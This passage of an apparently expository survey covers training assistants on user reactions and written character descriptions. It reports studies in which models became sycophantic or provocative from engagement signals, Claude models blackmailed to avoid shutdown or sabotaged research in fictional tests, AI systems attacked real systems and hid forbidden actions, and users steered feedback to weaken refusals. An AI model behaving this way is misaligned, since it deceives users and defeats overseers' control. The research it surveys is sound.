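Another study had less success with the content of complaints. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o mini write new replies where users had complained about the original, with or without seeing the complaint, then ran SFT on the results. With WildChat data, showing GPT-4o mini the complaint raised Vicuna 7B's score on MT-Bench from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10, but lowered its score on WildBench, where requests are longer and more detailed, from 28.0 to 23.4. Mistral 7B's WildBench score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. One explanation they offer is that learning to guess unstated wishes makes a model worse at following clear requests exactly. The new replies can also contain facts the user supplied only later, which could teach a model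 to invent details, as happened with STaR-GATE.

Peng and colleagues tried to replace the paid comparisons altogether by training a reward model on users' reactions. They sorted reactions in WildChat into four levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction, and dropped those that were unclear, which left about 186,000 examples. The reward model estimates the chance that a reaction will exceed each level, and its score is

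$$R = 1 + P(\text{level}>1) + P(\text{level}>2) + P(\text{level}>3)$$

If these chances are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reply scores 2.6 out of 4. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.0 on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, while the best conventional models scored about 95. On a harder test, in which the worse reply has the more attractive style, it scored 69.7, and the best of the others scored 62.8. Users seem less easily impressed than paid judges by long, well-formatted mistakes, perhaps because they have to use the answer.

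### When reactions reward bad behaviour

Users who complain usually say what they are complaining about. Other reactions, such as continuing to talk or clicking a thumbs-up, are easier to collect but can have many causes. The MIT chatbots of 2020 learned to be relentlessly cheerful from signals like these.

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) compared several such signals using 3.1 million messages from users of BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would produce it. BlenderBot then wrote 20 possible replies and the classifier picked one, so the chatbot was not retrained. GPT-3.5 checked the chosen replies for unwanted qualities.

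| Signal used to pick the reply | Controversial (%) | Unfriendly (%) | Asks for information (%) | Annotators preferred it / BlenderBot's usual reply (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 9.0 | 32.5 | – |
| The user replies at all | 24.5 | 12.5 | 47.5 | 32 / 33 |
| The user writes at least 20 words | 17.0 | 12.5 | 46.0 | 43 / 31 |
| The user sounds joyful and writes at least 5 words | 8.5 | 6.0 | 49.0 | 36.5 / 27 |

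Picking replies that kept people talking made the bot more provocative, because annoyed users also reply. Picking replies that users answered with joy halved the share of controversial replies, though Pang and colleagues point out that this might steer the bot away from serious subjects. All three signals led the bot to ask more questions, but some were off topic and may have served mainly to keep the user talking. GPT-3.5's labels matched the researchers' own a little over 90 percent of the time, so the smaller differences in the table are unreliable.

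OpenAI met a similar problem in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes, such as the use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish separate tests of each change, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

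Before the release, OpenAI checked the update partly with the same kind of evidence it had used in training. It tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used the product. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

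In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That would help only with users who eventually tire of flattery. Sycophancy also arises with paid raters, but they can at least follow instructions to mark it down.

### Users who never complain

Many failures don't show in the user's next message. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 WildChat conversations. It labelled 63 percent as containing some kind of failure, and in 79 percent of those the user gave no open sign of it. The 79 percent is partly due to conversations with only one user message, where the user never responded to the reply. Among longer conversations, the share was still 50 percent. One common kind of failure was a plausible reply to something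 the user had not meant. For example, a user who wanted a message for a wedding card might get a speech instead, take a few lines from it and leave.

The researchers also had four recent models answer 2,000 of the opening messages. Failures fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without clarifying in 21.7 percent of replies, down from 39.5 percent for the original models, but gave more than the user needed in 27.9 percent, up from 17.2 percent. Users seldom complain that a reply gave them too much, so training on complaints may do little about this breach of the maxim of quantity.

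A polite reply to a failed task can do more harm than no reply, because the failure may then be used as a good example in training. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran small models as shopping and customer-service agents and retrained them each night on tasks that simulated users seemed happy with. A separate model classified the users' reactions. One version counted remarks such as a polite thank-you for trying as approval, and three of the five shopping agents trained with it collapsed after the first night's training. An improved version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of five agents trained with it stayed close to the best achievable level for two weeks, then declined slowly because they had too few examples to learn from.

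In customer service, the reader interpreted customers' reactions correctly but still chose bad examples to learn from. Customers could not see whether the agent had changed their booking or account, and 80 percent of the tasks the agent learned from were failures they had thanked it for. A chat user who accepts a confident false answer also doesn't know that the agent has failed. These agents had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so larger models might cope better with bad examples, but no model can learn from a user's reaction something the user did not know.

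### Consent and privacy

WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations before they began, but those conversations can include private details about people who gave no such consent. A request for a message for a sister's wedding, for example, may include her name, her illness and an old family quarrel. Liu and colleagues warn that training on such data risks leaking private details.

Removing names does not make a collection of conversations anonymous. WildChat replaces each internet address with a code and includes the user's country and state. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used these fields to link conversations that probably came from the same person, but this method can make mistakes, so its results for individual users are uncertain. Meta's approach needs this kind of linking because it builds a profile from each person's history. Jin and colleagues list personalisation that protects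 privacy as future work, and Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and oversight in any use of such data.

Kongsilp proposes training on the user's own device, which would keep the conversations private. The model would then learn from only one person. That suits an assistant meant to fit its owner, but it loses the benefit of learning from many different users, which Jin and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both found.

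### Manipulating the signal

Anyone who can talk to the assistant can influence its training. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour over many conversations, and that SDPO cannot tell sincere from hostile feedback. Praise can also be an unreliable signal. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praised replies were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the assistant for breaking its rules, to encourage it to continue. To reduce such risks, Shi and colleagues told the model that wrote their preferred replies to keep them safe, and filtered some conversations, but they do not consider these measures foolproof.

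Large numbers of automated messages could also distort the data. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found huge spikes in WildChat's later daily traffic and excluded everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of the activity that was not real conversation.

A small amount of bad feedback can do considerable damage. Users often complain when an assistant rightly refuses a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 such complaints among their 186,000 examples. Their smaller reward model preferred the refusal on 90.4 percent of sensitive test prompts with the corrections, compared with 28.5 percent without them. But the corrections also lowered the model's accuracy on harmless prompts that deserved a helpful answer, from 97.0 to 72.0 percent. The users who complained were probably acting separately, but a group trying to weaken a model's refusals might need only a few hundred messages.

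## Training a character from a written description

Training on users' reactions can pull a model towards flattery, or towards whatever a determined group wants. To avoid depending on those reactions, a developer can write a description of how the assistant should behave and generate the training data from it. This method, called character training, aims to shape an assistant's manner and its apparent values together. Anthropic's current description of Claude is the constitution it published in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), no document can anticipate every value that might come up in millions of daily conversations, so the company tries to cultivate "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually".

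Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its full method for training a character from a written description. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version in *Open Character Training*. They trained three small chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to adopt each of 11 personas, including humorous, poetic, loving, sycophantic and malicious ones. For most personas, the only human work was writing about ten statements, with five sample prompts for each.

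### From a statement to a preference pair

Maiya and colleagues' statements describe the assistant in the first person, whereas Anthropic's 2022 constitution instructed a judge that compared replies. One statement for the "nonchalant" persona begins, "I comfortably shrug off minor errors, misunderstandings, or inconveniences". The researchers wrote five prompts for each statement and had a larger Llama model write 45 more. In one of the nonchalant prompts, the user has sent their boss an embarrassing typo and asks what to do.

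A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a prompt with all the persona's statements in its system prompt, along with an instruction to express these traits without mentioning them. The untrained student answers the same prompt without the statements. In an invented example, the teacher says that everyone makes this kind of mistake and a quick "oops" will do, while the student lists five steps for a professional apology. The teacher's reply is the chosen response in a DPO pair, and the student's is the rejected one. The researchers leave the statements out of the training data so that the student learns to reply like the teacher without instructions.

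The teacher's reply is chosen automatically, without anyone comparing the two replies, so a clarifying question would not have to beat a finished answer. If a developer wrote a statement such as "I would rather check than guess", the teacher might answer the wedding request with "Is this for a card?", and that question would become the chosen reply. But the teacher would still have to notice that the request was unclear. Maiya and colleagues did not train a persona that prefers to check.

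The researchers trained on about 500 prompts written for the persona, plus the prompts from LIMA. They added a per-token KL penalty to the DPO loss, along with the SFT loss on the chosen replies, weighted at 0.1. The SFT term should counter DPO's tendency to make the chosen replies less likely.

As with Olmo 3's delta pairs, the student may learn any difference between the two models that wrote the replies. With $c$ for the constitution, $p_T$ for the teacher and $p_S$ for the student, the implied reward that Blank and colleagues described splits into two parts:

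$$\log\frac{p_T(y \mid x, c)}{p_S(y \mid x)} = \log\frac{p_T(y \mid x, c)}{p_T(y \mid x)} + \log\frac{p_T(y \mid x)}{p_S(y \mid x)}$$

GLM's replies differ from the student's partly because GLM was given the constitution and partly because the two models differ in other ways, such as formatting or readiness to back down. If the student acted as its own teacher, with the constitution in its prompt, only the constitution's effect would remain. Training another copy of the student on replies that GLM wrote without a constitution would also have helped to separate the two effects.

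### Reflections and self-conversations

After DPO, the student writes 12,000 texts for a round of SFT. Of these, 10,000 are answers to ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a letter to an earlier version of itself or an encyclopedia-style biography. In one biography, the Llama model trained to be nonchalant claimed that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The other 2,000 are ten-turn conversations in which the model plays both speakers. Half of these leave the subject open, and the rest invite the model to reflect on itself. Maiya and colleagues found the conversations much more varied than the answers.

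This extra round helped the persona last beyond the first reply. In one test, the original model answered a prompt in its usual style, the user said "Tell me more", and a trained model wrote the next reply. A classifier then predicted the persona, and the table gives its F1 score, where 1 means no mistakes.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
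| DPO, then reflections and self-conversations | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The models in the second row had also trained on about 8 million more tokens of in-character text, so the result does not show that reflection works better than the same amount of ordinary conversation. The researchers suggest testing this by varying the amount and source of the data. The self-conversations are poor practice for grounding because both speakers have the same character, and neither has a hidden need, such as a message for a card, that the other must discover.

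### Which traits the models favoured

To measure a change in character, Maiya and colleagues gave a model two traits from a list of 144, such as "pedantic" and "supportive". The model had to pick one without naming it and then respond to a request from WildChat. GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the reply expressed. The researchers used 25,000 of these judgements to rank the traits by Elo score, and they call the results revealed preferences. They avoided asking models to describe themselves because these descriptions match people's impressions only weakly.

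Before training, Qwen favoured a methodical, formal manner, Llama was more colloquial, and Gemma was excitable and even anxious. Training with the loving constitution made the three models' rankings much more alike. Their average Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, rose from 0.44 to 0.87. The correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

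where $d_i$ is the difference between a trait's positions in two rankings and $n$ is the number of traits. With 144 traits, the rise means that the typical (root-mean-square) difference in a trait's position fell from about 44 places to about 21.

Training also suppressed traits that conflicted with the constitution. Llama became less arrogant when trained on either the loving persona or "flourishing", which puts humanity's good first. The flourishing version emphasised ethics more and was less sycophantic, while the loving version became gentler and more contemplative. Maiya and colleagues conclude that the models learned the intent of a constitution as well as its explicit wording.

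The same judge scored the models before and after training, so its scores are good evidence that their replies changed in a consistent direction. They do not establish that people would find the loving model warm. They also don't show whether a model prefers a trait or expresses it out of habit, since a model that has learned to write lovingly may do so even when it tries to follow the other trait. GLM also wrote the chosen replies for all three students, so the students may have converged partly on GLM's style. The researchers acknowledge the risk of circularity and recommend using human raters and other judges.

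### Staying in character

A developer could create a persona with less computation by putting the statements in the system prompt, or could use activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations as it writes. To test how robust each method was, Maiya and colleagues added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" to 500 prompts and checked whether the classifier could still recognise the persona. System prompts often failed. Steering worked well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and character training did best on average.

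Whether this robustness is desirable depends on the instruction. One of the eight instructions was "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style." A poetic assistant that keeps using metaphors after this request passes the test, even though it has ignored what the user asked for. A developer would want the character to withstand attempts to make the assistant cruel but give way when a user asks for plain prose, and the test counts resistance as success in both cases.

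Character training also produced more coherent replies, again with GLM as the judge. For Llama, GLM rated the trained model's replies more coherent than the prompted model's 89 percent of the time, and more coherent than the steered model's 78 percent of the time. For Gemma, the trained model beat the prompted one only 56.5 percent of the time, with a standard error of 6.2 points, so that difference could be due to chance.

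The training caused some small losses in general ability. The researchers tested three personas on five standard benchmarks and reported notable losses only for the malicious one, whose constitution included instructions to mislead people. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 percent to 47.9 with the flourishing persona and 47.4 with the loving one. The standard errors were 1.2 points, so those losses are unlikely to be due to chance. The same two models gained more than 10 points on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

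The published examples suggest that training on a description of character can change conversational habits the description doesn't mention. When a user told Llama that their grandfather was dying, the original model offered seven numbered suggestions, including a plan for after his death. The version trained to be loving gave its sympathy in a few sentences and asked what memories the user treasured most. When someone asked how to convince a doctor that they didn't need an MRI scan, the original refused to help "deceive" the doctor, while the flourishing version asked whether the worry was cost, discomfort or radiation. Neither version's constitution mentions asking questions. Character training can also make answers less clear. The poetic version answered a question about the population of the United States with rivers, tapestries and autumn leaves, which breaks the maxims of quantity and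 manner. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations and did not count how often the models asked questions.

### Reasons for good conduct

Anthropic has tested training from a written description on more serious behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model works as an email agent and learns that a manager plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail. The researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and averaged each version's rate of misconduct over three such tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

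| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3 |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1 |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1 |

Showing the model thousands of examples of good behaviour helped surprisingly little. For the third row, the researchers generated the replies with added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules, and removed those instructions before training. These replies discussed the ethics of the situation instead of only passing up the chance to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but the added instructions may have improved the replies in other ways, so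 the experiment does not isolate the effect of giving reasons. The reasons appeared in the visible replies because the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning mode.

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma. For example, someone who protects a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The tests are very different because Claude itself has to act in them, but the advice data worked as well as 28 times as much data resembling the tests. It also did better on a broader automated check for misbehaviour, where training aimed at one kind of test might be expected to help less.

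Most of the benefit came from the last step in preparing the advice, in which Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit it better, much as Anthropic's models had revised harmful replies in 2022. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent, barely below the untrained model's 22 percent, so training on advice about ethics was not enough unless the replies were also good. The reward model from Anthropic's RLHF was a poor measure of quality here. Using it to select examples of good behaviour gave worse results than using a language model that simply checked for misconduct.

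### Documents and stories about Claude

Kutasov and colleagues also taught the constitution through ordinary-looking documents. Claude wrote blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discussed the constitution, some of them critically. The researchers trained a model on these documents during midtraining, the stage after pretraining, and then gave it a small amount of general chat training.

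The researchers expected documents to work because a pretrained model already learns facts about the world from similar text. Models trained on the same material as questions and answers recalled the constitution less accurately and made up more about it. The researchers suspect that a model trained to answer questions about unfamiliar facts may learn that the assistant invents answers. The two formats produced closer results on open-ended questions about values.

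Kutasov and colleagues also used fictional stories to show why a character acts as it does. Claude wrote about 12,000 stories in which an AI sets boundaries, handles self-criticism or stays calm. None was specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations with users. Training on the documents and stories together cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The starting rate is higher than in the earlier table because these models had received little chat training and the figure covers only blackmail. Adding the stories cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with using the documents alone. The researchers don't know whether the emphasis on psychological health mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

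This approach needs much more text than the others. The largest collection had more than 300 million tokens, compared with about 14 million per persona for Maiya and colleagues' method, and the rate of blackmail was still falling as the collection grew. But both groups found that text about a character added to the effect of examples of the character in action.

The researchers put four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on constitution documents, through the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The three kept their lead over the fourth, and their behaviour improved further. But this training rewarded the kind of conduct the documents described, so it did not test whether a character lasts under rewards that conflict with it, which is the harder case for conversation. In the larger Olmo 3 model, reinforcement learning that improved maths and coding undid part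 of the earlier gain in chat.

### How widely a character spreads

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, partly to anticipate how training will shape its models' alignment. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that the need to investigate such incidents is one reason the team changed its priorities.

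Kutasov and colleagues found several cases in which good behaviour did not spread far. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, and it did not carry over well to tasks in which the model acted on its own. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Models that had learned the constitution from documents still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. The success of the advice data shows that training can carry over to a very different setting, but Lindsey's account, written seven months later, suggests that Anthropic still needs better ways to predict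 when this will happen.

Manner may spread more easily than conduct. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models on bad advice about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the same fault appeared in other subjects. Some of the training data was sycophantic and some unsafe. Across models and training settings, the two rates approximately followed

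$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\mathrm{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\mathrm{trained}})$$

where $p_{\mathrm{trained}}$ is the rate on the subject used in training, $p_{\mathrm{new}}$ is the rate on another subject, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For sycophancy, $\alpha$ was near 0 and $\beta$ near 1, so a model that flattered users about legal questions did so almost as often about sport. Unsafe advice spread less. As an illustration, with $\alpha$ at −1 and $\beta$ at 0.6, a fault that appears in 90 percent of replies on the trained subject would appear in about 41 percent on the new one.

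If other aspects of tone behave like sycophancy, a developer could teach warmth or brevity on a few subjects and expect it to appear on most others. But Mukherjee and colleagues tested only one style, trained it directly from examples rather than from a written description, and varied only the subject of the advice. Learning when to ask a clarifying question requires recognising unclear requests, which is a different kind of generalisation from carrying a style across subjects such as law and sport.

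The wording of the description may also matter. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which trained models to be cautious about risk, recommends describing who the model is ("I am risk-averse") rather than giving rules such as "Whenever X, I do Y". Gemma improved only after more than about 2 million tokens of training, and results on Qwen were weaker. A description that works for one model may therefore need more data for another, or may not work at all.

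### From blackmail to wedding cards

Anthropic's experiments test rare situations in which nearly everyone agrees on what the assistant should not do, such as blackmail. Conversational norms apply to every message, and the right choice depends on the user. For example, how long a wedding message should be depends on whether it is for a card. The 28-fold reduction in data may therefore not apply to teaching an assistant to ask clarifying questions or reply concisely.

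The finding about reasons seems more likely to carry over. A rule to ask about unclear requests doesn't specify how unclear a request has to be. Clark and Brennan's principle of saving joint effort provides a reason that could be used to decide new cases. A developer could have a model write replies that apply this reason, along with documents and stories that explain it, then train on this material and compare the result with training on good questions alone. The examples would need to include plenty of clear requests that the assistant answers without asking anything. Otherwise the model might learn to ask all the time, as CollabLLM tended to do outside the task it was trained on.

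Ethical training data also teaches a way of talking, whether or not the developer intends it. In an example that Kutasov and colleagues picked at random, the person protecting the power grid asks what threshold to set. Claude replies in more than 500 words, declines to name a number, and ends by asking which of two follow-up discussions would help. That may suit a decision that could cut off power to thousands of people. Mukherjee and colleagues' results on sycophancy raise the possibility that this manner would spread to small requests, where it would be excessive.

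Maiya and colleagues' measure could detect part of this, because its 144 traits include "concise", "verbose" and "questioning". It would show whether a new description had made a model ask more questions or write less, but not whether the questions came at the right moments. Testing that requires conversations with people who know what they meant. Anthropic's study of values is closer to ordinary use because it analysed 300,000 real conversations, and one of its four scales runs from emotional warmth to rigour. The Claude models in that study differed slightly in their character training but also in many other aspects of fine-tuning, so Anthropic says the method may eventually make it possible to link particular values to particular training choices.
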